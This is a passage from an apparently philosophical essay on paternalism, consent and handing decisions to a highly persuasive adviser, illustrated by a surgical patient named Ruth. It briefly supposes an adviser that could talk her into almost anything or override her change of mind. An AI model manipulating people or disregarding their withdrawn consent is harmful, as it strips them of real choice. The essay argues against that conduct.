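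Cholbi (2016) finds two ideas in Mill about what is wrong with paternalism: that it interferes with a person's liberty to act as they want, and that it influences people by means that are less than fully rational. If the second is right, the adviser could treat Ruth paternalistically without removing any of her options. A patient can usually defend her view in a ten-minute discussion with a doctor of ordinary persuasive skill, but Savulescu's advice becomes riskier when the person arguing is far more persuasive than she is.

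This is a problem for anyone who relies on consent to limit an adviser's power. If the adviser could get Ruth to agree to almost anything, her agreement would be very weak evidence of what she wants. The adviser could reduce the danger by keeping its forecasts separate from its recommendations, and by telling her about patients who regretted the operation as well as patients who didn't. It could also stop arguing once she has understood the case against her choice. She might then talk it over with someone who has no stake in her decision.

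### Handing over a decision

Ruth could still give the adviser authority by asking it to decide for her. People do something like this when they hire an investment manager or ask their doctor to choose a treatment for them. The adviser's intelligence would be a good reason to choose it. But the authority would come from Ruth, and she could give it to someone less intelligent whom she trusted more.

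Suppose the adviser decides on the operation and Ruth changes her mind the night before. If she can withdraw her permission, the adviser loses its authority at that moment, however sure it is that she is wrong. It can point out that she expected to panic and ask whether she is panicking now. It can't dismiss her change of mind just because it disagrees with her.

It is less clear whether she could have made the arrangement permanent. According to Arneson, Feinberg's idea of sovereignty includes a right to give up almost all of one's later freedom. But Mill wouldn't let people sell themselves into slavery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia explains as limiting a person's freedom now to protect their autonomy later. Someone with bipolar disorder who asks her doctors to ignore her refusals during her next episode is giving up a little freedom for a purpose of her own. Someone who permanently handed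 every decision to a superior adviser would be much closer to Mill's slave, even if the adviser always chose well.
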